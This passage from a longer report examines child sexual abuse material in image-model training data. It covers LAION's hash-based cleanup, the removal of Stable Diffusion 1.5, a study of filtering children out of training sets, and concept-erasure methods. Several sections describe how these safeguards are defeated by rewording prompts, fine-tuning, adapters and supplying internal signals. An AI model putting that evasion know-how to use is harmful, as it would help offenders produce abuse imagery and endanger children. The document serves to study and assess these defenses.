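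LAION (2024) released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It found the abuse links without needing to open them, by comparing hashes of known CSAM from three sources with hashes of the dataset's pictures that it had computed in early 2023.

| Source of hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
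| Thiel's audit | 3,114 | 1,714 |

Some matches appear in more than one row, and LAION removed 2,236 different links in all. The two hotlines' lists account for at most 1,147 of them, so LAION found nearly half the links only because Thiel had already audited the dataset. A hotline's list alone would probably not have been enough when LAION first compiled the data, and exact matching with the IWF's list would have caught almost nothing.

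LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to CSAM known to its partners, and says this refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands. The number probably overstates how many of those links still work, since many will have stopped working. But the original dataset could have contained more CSAM than this, because LAION used exact hashes, which miss a known picture if someone has resized or re-saved it, and no hash list covers abuse images that the hotlines have never seen. Amazon accepted loose matches when it scanned its own training data, but a high share of its matches were false positives.

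### Protecting victims and changing models

Removing CSAM from a dataset can stop pictures of real victims from circulating and make a model less able to produce new CSAM. Re-LAION-5B is much better suited to the first purpose than to the second.

Each time a laboratory downloaded the pictures listed in LAION-5B, it risked making new copies of child abuse images. People who use the cleaned list avoid copying the images that LAION identified, which helps the children in them even if it has no effect on any model.

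Stanford reported the images' web addresses to NCMEC and the Canadian centre so that websites could remove the images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that some had come from mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. Thiel said these companies usually check images when users upload them, so an image can remain online if someone posted it before the checks began or before a hotline added its hash. He suggested that the companies rescan their older files.

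None of this changed Stable Diffusion 1.5, because its developers had finished training it in 2022 and removing links from a dataset does not alter the weights of a model already trained on it. A model trained on Re-LAION-5B might also be able to produce CSAM, depending on which version its developer used. LAION released one version that keeps most of the adult sexual images and another, called "research-safe", that removes most of them. Both exclude the known abuse links, but neither sets out to remove photographs of children in general. The first version therefore still combines adult sexual images with photographs of children, which Mostaque had tried to avoid. LAION requires people to state their affiliation before they download either version, and strongly advises against using them for commercial products.

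LAION also could not recall old copies. Stanford's researchers stressed that no central authority holds the pictures, because each user downloads a separate set. LAION could urge laboratories to switch to the new list, but could not force them to.

Thiel had told Hendrix that "the majority of the harm is really in the models". When LAION released the cleaned dataset, Thiel praised the improvement and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

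### The removal of version 1.5

Runway had removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face the day before, on 29 August 2024, describing the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained. A few days earlier David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still available while he was preparing an article on the subject. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) presents the removal as a victory that seemed to follow from such questions. The timing supports this, but Runway never confirmed it. Hugging Face said only that it had not taken the model down itself.

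People had downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face more than six million times in the previous month, more than any other image generator on the site. There may have been fewer users than downloads, since one person or program can download the same file repeatedly, but the count shows that the model was still widely used almost two years after its release.

By 7 September someone had re-uploaded the model to the same site, and Hugging Face later listed 2.36 million downloads for it. That is fewer than before, but the two figures may not cover equal periods, and some users had probably moved to newer models. The removal may have made the model slightly harder to find, but it was still readily available.

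Civitai also continued to offer version 1.5, along with hundreds of models derived from it. The company told IEEE Spectrum that it did not know what data the model had learned from and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Thiel had estimated that there were probably thousands of derived models in total. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had told O'Brien and Hadero in 2023 that "we can't take that back," referring to the copies on private computers.

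### Did users move to the filtered version?

The available evidence suggests that few users moved to version 2. In December 2023, a year after its release, the Stanford report still described version 1.5 as "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery". *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) selected the five most downloaded Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face in June 2024. These were versions 1.4 and 1.5 and three models newer than version 2. Many users were evidently willing to move to a newer model, but not to version 2.

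Users also had reasons unrelated to the filter to stay with version 1.5 or wait for something better. Stability AI had replaced the text encoder, the component that interprets prompts, and many prompts that had worked well in version 1 no longer did. In particular, users could no longer imitate some popular artists by naming them. Download counts can't separate people who had these reasons from people who wanted sexual images.

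Thorn found that the most popular tools for making AI-generated CSAM on offenders' forums were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on adult pornography. In June 2023, about 66% of the AI-generated abuse images in its sample looked photorealistic. In a later analysis the share was 82.8%, although AI images still made up only about 1% of the abuse files that members shared. The most popular tools were still based on version 1.5, so offenders did not need a new base model to make more realistic images. Fine-tuning and better software probably account for much of the improvement.

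## An experiment in removing children from training data

Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 but kept images of children. A developer can instead remove the images of children. A model trained without them should be unable to generate sexual images of children, however much adult pornography it was trained on. Child-safety organisations recommended a version of this approach in 2024, before anyone had measured whether it works.

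Creţu, Kireev and colleagues made the first such measurement in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025). They trained image models on data with and without pictures of children and asked more than a thousand people to judge the results. They presented the work in 2026 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference.

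### The advice and the pledges

The advice comes from *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which Thorn wrote with the non-profit All Tech Is Human and several companies, including Stability AI, Civitai and Hugging Face. *Safety by Design* asks anyone training an open-source image, video or audio model to make "best efforts" to keep children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. A developer can comply by removing either the content involving children or the adult sexual content.

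Thorn rates each measure as "incremental" or "significant", and describes a "significant" measure as "a game-changing intervention". It rates separating children from sexual content in training data as "significant", arguing that this makes a model harder to misuse directly and harder to fine-tune for abuse.

The evidence for that rating was thin. Thorn lists two studies as background, including Okawa and colleagues' experiment with coloured circles and triangles. Such work shows that models can combine concepts they learned separately, but not how thoroughly a developer must remove one concept from the training data to prevent this. Thorn also warned that cleaning the data too heavily could make a model worse at harmless tasks.

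According to Thorn (2024), ten companies committed to the paper's general principles in April 2024: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Stability AI, Mistral AI, Civitai and Metaphysic. Invoke joined them in July. The companies agreed to "address the risk" of having children and adult sexual content in the same training data, but the text leaves the method to them. This is looser than the pledge to follow the recommendations that Creţu and colleagues attribute to many companies. Meta (2024) said it would apply the principles "as appropriate". In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI promised annual transparency reports from 2025.

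A company could therefore argue that it had kept its pledge without removing any pictures of children. Eighteen months later, Thorn said in its progress report *Safety by Design* (2025) that leading companies had filtered several training datasets for CSAM, but that more of them needed measures against models combining children with sexual content. The companies had supplied this information, and Thorn had not checked it. Ana-Maria Creţu told CISPA, the German research centre where she works, that many companies publicly support child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well those measures work.

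### Measuring how hard a picture is to get

Testing cannot prove that an image model will never produce a certain kind of picture, because nobody can try every prompt with every pattern of starting noise. Creţu and colleagues therefore ask how much work it takes to get one, using the idea of a security game from cryptography. An adversary who has access to the model's weights may first alter the model. With or without that step, the adversary then chooses a prompt, generates a picture, and wins if it shows what they wanted. A model is more secure when it is harder for the adversary to win.

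Suppose that one attempt, or query, succeeds with probability r. It fails with probability 1 − r, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^n

If r is 0.2, 13 queries give a 94.5% chance of success and 14 give 95.6%, so the adversary needs 14 queries to be at least 95% sure of getting a picture. Creţu and colleagues call this number Q and use it as their main measure of difficulty. When r is small, Q is roughly 3/r, so a safeguard that reduces r to a tenth of its value increases the number of queries needed about tenfold.

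A developer also has to decide how long the model should hold out. The full criterion is

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

where t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, t₂ is the time needed to make and check one picture, and t_max is the time the developer wants an abuser to need. Creţu and colleagues suggest 20 years as a possible t_max.

At ten seconds per image, an adversary who does not adapt the model can make 14 queries in less than two and a half minutes. For querying alone to take him 20 years, the model would have to produce the image he wants only about once in 21 million attempts.

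Users of a hosted model can usually only send prompts, so its security depends on Q, the number of queries an abuser needs. With an open-weight model, an abuser can spend time t₁ adapting the model once and raise the chance of success on every later query. Q then falls to a few attempts, so the left-hand side of the criterion is little more than t₁. Creţu and colleagues conclude that a safeguard for open weights should make adapting the model about as much work as training a new one from scratch. Existing adaptation methods take less than an hour.

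Even this result is too favorable to the developer, because the formula assumes that every abuser adapts the model himself. For someone who downloads an adapter made by another person, t₁ is close to zero.

### Finding the children

To remove pictures of children, a developer first has to find them, and paying people to look through billions of images would be extremely expensive. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic methods. Some estimate age from faces, some ask a model that can interpret images a question about the picture, and others examine only the caption.

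The researchers tested the methods on two sets of hand-labelled pictures. One had 10,000 pictures from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and the other had 2,000 from LAION-Face, a part of LAION's data in which software had detected faces. They counted anyone under 18 as a child, whether in a photograph or a drawing, even if only part of the body was visible. The best method of each type performed as follows.

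| Test set | What the method examined | Child images found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Picture | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Picture | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The method that found 93.9% of the child images flagged a picture if either an image-reading model or a list of 556 words indicated a child. The word list caught some children the model missed, but it also matched parts of unrelated words, such as "brat" in "celebration". About two-thirds of the pictures the combined method flagged showed no child. The CC3M test set contained only pictures of people, so the 35% error rate applies to pictures of adults, and the rate may be lower for landscapes or furniture. The method still removed 27% of the whole CC3M dataset, though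 only about 7% of its pictures show children.

A detector with a small miss rate still leaves many pictures of children in a large dataset. If 7% of 2 billion pictures show children, a detector that misses 6.1% of those 140 million pictures leaves about 8.5 million.

The computing time needed for filtering is a smaller obstacle for a big company. At the speed that Creţu and colleagues measured, one processor would need more than ten years to check 2 billion pictures, but the work is easy to divide, so a thousand processors could finish in about four days. The most accurate method for LAION-Face was far slower and relied on paid commercial services. The researchers estimated that it would take 11,920 days to check the whole dataset, so they used the CC3M method for that half of the study too. The CC3M method found only 87.3% of the child images in LAION-Face, compared with the 94% that summaries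 usually quote.

### What the filtered models could still draw

Creţu and colleagues then trained models of the same design as Stable Diffusion 1, using 2.3 million pictures from CC3M and 34.3 million from LAION-Face. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on those left after filtering. They kept the starting weights and the order of the pictures the same so that differences between the two models would come from the filter.

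The researchers could not legally test the models on CSAM, so they asked for images of a child wearing glasses, with glasses standing in for sexual content. The filter targeted only children, so adults in glasses stayed in the data, just as adult pornography would stay in a real training set. They also chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether that person looks like a child.

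Whether a generated face belongs to a child is a matter of judgement, so the researchers recruited 1,135 people online to rate the pictures. Each person saw 12 pictures from a single experiment and rated, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were that each one showed a child wearing glasses. An average of five people rated each picture. The researchers counted a rating as a success for the adversary if the rater was at least slightly confident.

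The filter clearly affected these ratings, but it did not make the pictures hard to get. An adversary needed 12 prompts to be 95% sure of getting an image of a child wearing glasses from the filtered CC3M model, and nine from the filtered LAION-Face model. When the researchers searched more systematically for prompts that worked, the numbers fell to nine and seven.

CISPA puts the extra effort at up to about ten queries, which implies that the unfiltered model needed only about two. By the formula, a Q of 12 corresponds to a success rate of 22–24% per prompt, and a Q of two to at least 78%. The filter therefore cut the success rate by roughly 70%. A person who can make another picture within seconds would hardly notice the difference, even though a developer could accurately publish that figure as a strong result.

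The children in the filtered models' pictures also looked older. Among the CC3M pictures that counted as successes, raters put the average age at 7.6 for the unfiltered model and 15.0 for the filtered one. For LAION-Face, the averages were 7.4 and 15.4. One likely reason is that detectors miss teenagers more often than toddlers, so most of the children left in the data are older.

Q counts pictures of a 17-year-old and a five-year-old equally, so it does not capture this change. Getting a picture of a young child from a filtered model would have taken more than 12 attempts, though the study does not give a figure. The filter may therefore protect younger children somewhat better than the main result suggests. The shift makes little legal difference, since the American definition of CSAM that Creţu and colleagues use covers everyone under 18.

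Fine-tuning cancelled the protection that filtering gave. After fine-tuning, the filtered models needed at most one more prompt than the unfiltered ones, and filtering made no detectable difference to models that the researchers had adapted to a particular child's likeness.

A better detector may not solve this problem. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers tested an early version of Stable Diffusion with a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training. They could not get the model to draw the character by prompting alone. After they adapted the model, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

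A single cartoon cat is a much narrower gap in a model's training than all children, and the model could already generate cats. But a model trained without children could still generate adults, so it would not start from nothing either. The test at least makes it doubtful that an open-weight developer could solve the problem by finding the last 6%.

### What else disappeared

Filtering out pictures of children also removes the other things those pictures show. Creţu and colleagues prompted the models for a playground, a mother and a woman, 50 times each.

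The filtered LAION-Face model was much worse at generating playgrounds, while the filtered CC3M model was not significantly worse. The researchers think this is because every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in a playground usually belong to children, so the filter removed most of the playground pictures. CC3M has many pictures without people, so enough pictures of empty playgrounds probably remained.

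Mothers became easier to generate with the model trained on CC3M, perhaps because it no longer had to learn about mothers and babies together. But they also looked older, by about 12 years with CC3M and nine with LAION-Face. With LAION-Face, women and mothers more often appeared as paintings or other stylised pictures. The researchers noticed more mothers with head coverings, but did not measure this. These changes would matter to an illustrator or a maker of parenting leaflets, who would not know that a child-safety filter had caused them.

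The researchers then tried filters that wrongly flagged fewer pictures, to see whether the false alarms had caused the problems. This corrected the age of mothers generated by the model trained on LAION-Face, but the model trained on CC3M now generated significantly fewer playgrounds than the unfiltered model. Some of the damage seems to come from removing images of children, not just from the false alarms.

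A standard measure of image quality detected almost none of this. It compares generated pictures with real ones across thousands of prompts, so a model can lose the ability to generate playgrounds and still get nearly the same score. A developer who checked only that score would conclude that the filter had not made the model worse.

Removing more images from the training data would make a model less useful. Creţu and colleagues note that OpenAI researchers trained a version of GLIDE without any pictures of people and could not prompt it to generate people. That might prevent direct misuse, but few customers would want an image generator that can't draw people.

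### From small models and glasses to real abuse

The researchers used small models, each trained for about 480 processor-hours, compared with tens of thousands for Stable Diffusion. They argue that filtering would protect a full-sized model even less, because the same detector would miss more children in a larger dataset and larger models are better at combining learned concepts. They therefore treat the CC3M result as an upper limit on the difficulty that filtering creates.

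Their own comparison seems to support this, because the model trained on the larger dataset, LAION-Face, needed fewer prompts. But LAION-Face also had the weaker filter. The researchers estimated that children made up about 2% of the pictures left in LAION-Face and about 0.6% of those left in CC3M. The larger dataset therefore had both a higher number and a higher share of children, and the comparison can't show which made the difference.

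The share of unsafe pictures in the training data may matter more than their number, according to *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026). The team, which includes a researcher at the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, trained the same model on datasets with different amounts of violent, sexual and otherwise unsafe material. When 1.2% of the pictures were unsafe, a model trained on 1 million pictures and one trained on 8 million produced unsafe pictures at about the same rate (21.5% and 20.6%). When the team put the 96,000 unsafe pictures from the larger dataset into a dataset of only 1 million, the rate rose to 26.2%.

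If images of children behave like unsafe images in this respect, 8.5 million missed images in a dataset of 2 billion are less alarming than they sound, and the claim that larger datasets weaken the filter is less certain. This should reassure developers only slightly, because the filtered CC3M data had the lower share of children and 12 prompts were still enough.

Friedrich and colleagues also found that filtering the training data did not eliminate unsafe results. A model trained without any picture that their classifier flagged as unsafe still gave unsafe results for 16.6% of the test prompts, most of which were written to provoke them. Using only training pictures that four classifiers all rated safe lowered this only to 13.6%. They attributed much of the remainder to the model's ability to combine safe elements into unsafe pictures.

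Another part came from the text encoder. Replacing it with one trained to avoid unsafe meanings lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. Creţu and colleagues followed normal industry practice and used a ready-made text encoder that they had not filtered. Their filtered models may therefore have kept some knowledge of words for children, and a developer who also replaced the encoder might do better.

Friedrich and colleagues report that filtering caused no measurable loss of quality, but they relied on the kind of overall scores that had missed the effect on playgrounds. They also found that fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures raised the unsafe rate of their cleanest model from 16.6% to 25.3%, so users may make a filtered model less safe without meaning to. They tested no illegal content and say their figures are not evidence about whether any model can produce it.

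Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than a child wearing glasses. Their pictures show faces, often with no body, and the researchers could not check whether a model that can generate a child wearing glasses could also generate CSAM. The filter could therefore work better against CSAM than the glasses test suggests. Image models fail at some combinations of familiar things, as Stable Diffusion did with the unusually coloured panda, and a model that had seen very few children might fail at a harder combination than adding a pair of glasses.

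Some of the children the detector missed may have been wearing glasses. If so, the filtered models were trained on a few examples of exactly what the researchers asked for, and did not have to combine the concepts of children and glasses. Kale and colleagues' experiment with blond hair and eyeglasses avoids this problem because no training picture showed both. Its result supports the same conclusion, but it also used an easy combination.

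Kale and colleagues, who come closest to replying to the study, cite it as evidence that models can combine concepts even after a developer has removed 94% of the child images. They list the effect of partial cleaning among the field's open problems. Their own experiment suggests that a model begins to combine two concepts only after it has seen enough examples of each. Creţu and colleagues likewise think that a better detector might leave too few images of children for prompting alone to work, but neither group has shown how good the detector would have to be.

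Developers could instead remove the adult sexual content, which would also satisfy Thorn's advice. Creţu and colleagues chose children because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They also cite later studies in which Stable Diffusion 2 produced sexual images despite its filtered training data. However, in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, filtering affected nudity and sexual content more than any other category. Nobody has yet repeated the glasses test with the other half of the combination removed, so it is unclear which filter protects children better.

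For a hosted model, even a modest filter may be worth having. Twelve attempts on a monitored service give the operator 12 chances to block a prompt, suspend the account or report the user. Creţu and colleagues tested the filter alone and call for research on how it works alongside such controls, though they warn that an offender can spread his attempts over several accounts. On a private computer, the same 12 attempts take a few minutes and nobody sees them. Thorn addressed this advice to developers of open models, but Creţu and colleagues found that it gives no protection for those models.

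## Erasing a concept from a trained model

A developer who finds a problem after training can't fix it by filtering the data unless they train the model again. For Stable Diffusion 2, that took 150,000 hours of processor time. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) tested several models on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and still found them in 417 from version 2, which was trained on filtered data.

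Gandikota and colleagues proposed changing the finished model's weights so that it stops producing one chosen concept, a technique called concept erasure. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the concept's name, and on the same prompts it cut the 796 pictures to 134. An erased model has no separate filter for a user to switch off, and the researchers wrote that their approach "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Later experiments, some by the same researchers, have shown that it can be circumvented.

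### How Erased Stable Diffusion works

An image model can estimate the noise in a half-finished picture with or without a prompt. The difference between the two estimates is the prompt's effect on the picture. Image software normally strengthens this effect so that the result matches the prompt more closely. ESD trains the model to reverse the effect for one concept, so that a prompt naming the concept steers the picture away from it.

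Suppose a developer wants to erase French horns. ESD uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one that it edits. The edited copy starts drawing a picture from the words "French horn". The frozen copy then estimates the noise in the half-finished picture twice, with the words and without them, and ESD combines the two estimates into a target:

target = ε\*(x_t, t) − η [ε\*(x_t, c, t) − ε\*(x_t, t)]

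Here x_t is the half-finished picture at step t, c is the name of the concept, ε\* is the frozen copy's estimate, and η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure. Training adjusts the edited copy until its estimate for "French horn" is close to the target.

A real estimate consists of thousands of numbers, but one is enough to show the arithmetic. If the frozen copy estimates 0.8 with the words and 0.2 without them, the words have raised the estimate by 0.6. With η = 1, the target is

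0.2 − 1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.4

so in the edited copy the same words lower the estimate by 0.6. When the software exaggerates the prompt's effect, it now exaggerates the reversal. If it doubles the effect, the original model ends up at 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4 and the edited one at 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.0, assuming that the estimate without words has stayed at 0.2. Typing "French horn" now steers the picture away from French horns.

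A higher η erases more of the target concept but does more damage to other concepts. When Gandikota and colleagues tried to erase adult nudity with η = 1, they removed 83% of it and lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%. With η = 10, they removed 92% but lowered accuracy by 34%.

The researchers also made ten models, each with one object erased. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of the pictures that should have shown it, down from 78.2%. Recognition of the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. The results varied by object. Recognition of French horns fell from 99.6% to 0.4%, but recognition of churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, and in some pictures the model still drew the church and left out only the crosses.

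### Editing the layers that read the prompt

The words of a prompt influence the image through the network's cross-attention layers. When ESD edits only these layers, it is suited to erasing a concept tied to a name, such as an artist's style. ESD can also edit the other layers to erase content that can appear without being named in the prompt, such as nudity.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a later method, changes only the cross-attention layers. It calculates their new weights directly from an equation instead of training them gradually, so researchers call it a closed-form edit. The new weights make the erased name produce the same internal signal as a more general term, such as "a person" for a celebrity's name, and leave the signals for other words mostly unchanged. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, made an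 edit of this type in three seconds. Their method also looks for other text signals that would still produce the concept and redirects those too.

### What the benchmarks show

Benchmarks also measure whether the model can still draw related things and whether its pictures are still good, because a model that drew only grey squares would pass any test of whether it had stopped drawing cats. Most measure overall quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. A lower score is better.

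*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five methods on 206 concepts. The table gives the averages across 79 everyday objects for ESD, UCE and MACE, which combines a closed-form edit with fine-tuning. It converts the paper's erasure rates into the share of pictures that still showed the object.

| | Unedited model | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased object appeared when the prompt named it | 94.3% | 10.3% | 17.4% | 1.4% |
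| Erased object appeared when the prompt described it at length | 76.8% | 38.3% | 26.2% | 29.5% |
| Model could still draw similar objects | 94.5% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 79.4% |
| Model could still draw randomly chosen objects | 94.4% | 87.8% | 93.4% | 91.6% |
| FID | 42.85 | 34.81 | 34.64 | 43.90 |
| Seconds needed to erase one object | – | 839 | 47 | 94 |

All three methods worked much better against names than against descriptions. ESD cut the erased object's appearances by 89% when the prompt named it, but only by half when the prompt described it. MACE looks excellent if one tests only names. By the formula that Creţu and colleagues used for data filtering, a user would need about 213 attempts to be 95% sure of getting an object that MACE had erased. With a description, the number falls to nine. (These are rough figures, because the success rates are averages over many objects.)

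The FID scores don't reflect the damage to similar objects. ESD scored better than the unedited model, although the ESD models failed to draw about a quarter of the similar objects. Creţu and colleagues saw the same problem when their quality measure did not detect the disappearing playgrounds.

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) show how erasing one concept can affect related ones. After they erased "cat" with ESD, a classifier still recognised a cat in 14% of the pictures prompted with "cat", and a British Shorthair in 47% of those prompted with that breed. Recognition of panthers, an unintended target, fell from 84% to 42%. Another method, Receler, cut recognition of British Shorthairs to 14%, but recognition of tigers also fell, from 100% to 27%. Neither method harmed recognition of hot-air balloons or houses, so a test that used only such distant concepts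 would have found no harm.

Erasing a concept can also alter other objects in an image. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that after researchers erased "couch", a model given a prompt for a large couch could apply "large" to another object, such as a wine glass, and draw it bigger. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which covers 33 concepts, found no method that did best on every criterion.

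Most of these results come from early versions of Stable Diffusion and may not apply to newer models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) describes ESD as fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which removes noise on a different kind of schedule. Other methods work on newer models. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) reports erasing ten concepts at once from Z-Image by redirecting each to a substitute (cats became dogs, and wine became milk), while general quality stayed close to the original.

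### Erased concepts can return by accident

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether erasure survives ordinary fine-tuning. They erased concepts with seven methods, then fine-tuned the models on other pictures of the same general type. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they used pictures of different celebrities. They did not select pictures meant to bring the erased concepts back.

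The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept in pictures from four of the methods, before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

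After fine-tuning, ESD's erasure was almost completely gone. EraseDiff had looked nearly perfect before fine-tuning, so a good score at release is little indication of how long an erasure will last. Some models even produced an erased object unprompted, including one that drew a car when prompted for an aeroplane.

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain this with a simplified, linear model. Erasure suppresses the concept along certain directions in the weights, and fine-tuning then changes the weights along its own set of directions. If the two sets overlap at all, fine-tuning restores some of the concept. In a real network, the weights that help draw one celebrity's face also help draw another's, so some overlap is likely. But the proof covers only the linear case and doesn't predict how much of a concept will return in a full-sized model.

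The choice of fine-tuning pictures probably matters too. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns and then customised the models to draw a particular dog. A dog is much less similar to a gun than one celebrity is to another. With ESD, the rate at which guns appeared rose from 2% to 24%, so they returned less often than celebrities had. With UCE, it rose from 8% to 10%. The two studies also differ in other ways, so the choice of pictures may not explain the whole gap between ESD's results. With one set of prompts designed to get round ESD's erasure, the rate rose from 20% to 51% after customisation, but with another it fell from 47% to 24%.

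UCE held up well in both studies, possibly because it changes only the cross-attention layers. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that Van Gogh's style stayed erased under further training when ESD had edited only those layers, but came back when ESD had edited the others. UCE was less effective against unsafe content. Suriyakumar and colleagues used it to erase violence, hate, harassment and self-harm, then tested the model with prompts that usually produce such pictures. The model still gave unsafe results for 65% of the prompts before fine-tuning and 67% afterwards, a small rise because UCE had removed little to begin with.

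### Losing the word or losing the picture

After concept erasure, a model that no longer draws a church when asked may have lost either the ability to draw churches or only the connection between the word "church" and that ability. The pictures alone do not show which, because an image model produces something plausible even from a string of random letters.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call these possibilities destruction-based removal and guidance-based avoidance. The team included Gandikota and David Bau, who had helped invent ESD. They erased ten objects and three art styles with seven methods, then searched automatically for other inputs that would still produce the erased concepts.

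With ordinary prompts, the erased concept appeared in fewer than 5% of pictures for every method. The search raised this to 71% for UCE, 66% for the version of ESD that edits the cross-attention layers, and 32% for the version that edits the other layers. Most of these models could evidently still draw the concept, even though prompts that named it rarely produced it. *VisualErase* (2026) likewise describes many erasure methods as redirecting the model only when the prompt contains related text.

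Two other methods withstood the search much better. With gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to become worse at a concept, the rate stayed at 0.6%. With STEREO, which looks for ways around the erasure and trains against them, it reached 6%. But these models drew unrelated concepts correctly only 52–53% of the time, compared with 70–75% for UCE and ESD, so destroying the ability to draw a concept seems to do more damage to the model's ability to draw other things.

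The division is not strict. The Task Vector method kept the rate to 6% in the search, but when the researchers gave the model part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, it filled in the rest recognisably. Passing one kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a concept is gone.

This distinction may explain why UCE did so well after ordinary fine-tuning and so badly in the search. If UCE mainly breaks the link between a name and a picture, training on other subjects would not necessarily repair that link. The model would keep its ability to draw the concept, and a different input could still trigger it. The experiments used different concepts, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

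Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested whether erased concepts remain inside the network. They recorded the original model's internal response to a concept and supplied a small part of it to the edited model, without changing that model's weights or the prompt. Cats returned in 76% of the pictures from a model edited with UCE, while random signals of the same strength brought back none. Across six erasure methods, recovery was strong for objects and adult nudity but limited for most art styles and copyrighted characters, and Monet's style never returned.

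These figures probably overstate how well the test worked, since they come from the better of two variants for each concept and method, and the detector sometimes reacted to a texture or a part of the object. The signals also came from the original model, so they may have supplied information about cats instead of reactivating knowledge the edited model still had. Shi and colleagues say their test shows that the edited model can still respond to such signals, which is a narrower claim than saying the knowledge survived intact.

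### From cats and painters to child safety

All these experiments used lawful concepts. The results for names are the least relevant to child safety, because an edit can redirect the name of a celebrity or painter, but sexual content can appear without any particular word. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommended editing other layers for sexual content. In Wei and colleagues' benchmark, when prompts named the concept, ESD, UCE and MACE all had their lowest success rates on a group of unsafe concepts that included sexual content.

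CSAM combines things that a model can depict separately, so a developer could erase nudity and leave ordinary pictures of children alone, but this would also prevent lawful uses such as figure drawing. Erasing only the combination would preserve those uses, but the experiments with cats and celebrities do not show whether that is possible. The damage to pictures of panthers suggests that the developer would need to check ordinary pictures of children carefully afterwards.

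ESD needs no images of the concept it erases, which seems useful here because developers cannot legally possess CSAM. But at every training step, the method makes the model partly generate an image of the concept. A developer who used ESD to erase CSAM itself would have to determine whether even this partial generation is legal, and could not lawfully test the result. Erasing adult nudity instead avoids both problems.

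Erasure can reduce successful requests by around 90% when the prompt names the concept, so it is a real obstacle for someone who downloads an erased model and types in ordinary requests. It is a smaller obstacle for a persistent user, who can reword the request and try again, and it does not affect people who choose a model without the erasure.

Erasure offers very little protection against someone who retrains the model. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tried to restore objects that ESD and UCE had erased, and light fine-tuning brought them back in convincing detail. UCE's resistance to accidental return therefore did not protect it from a deliberate attempt. Li and colleagues propose a method that lasts better under ordinary customisation, but they acknowledge that neither it nor existing methods of this type offer a general guarantee against training on the erased concept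 itself.

Creţu and colleagues use the work of training a new model as their standard for open weights, and light fine-tuning takes far less work than that. Offenders on the forums that Thorn studied were already using models fine-tuned on adult pornography. If a developer had erased nudity from the base model, the same fine-tuning would have trained it on the missing concept.

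## Training models to resist harmful fine-tuning

Concept erasure controls what a model draws at release, but fine-tuning can bring the erased concept back. Some researchers therefore pursue a harder goal through tamper-resistant training, also called model immunisation. They want weights that still draw ordinary pictures well and that people can adapt for lawful purposes, such as learning an illustrator's ink style, as easily as before, but that are hard to retrain for prohibited ones. Someone who trains the model on prohibited pictures should get noise, or need so much time that he gives up.

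### A problem with two levels

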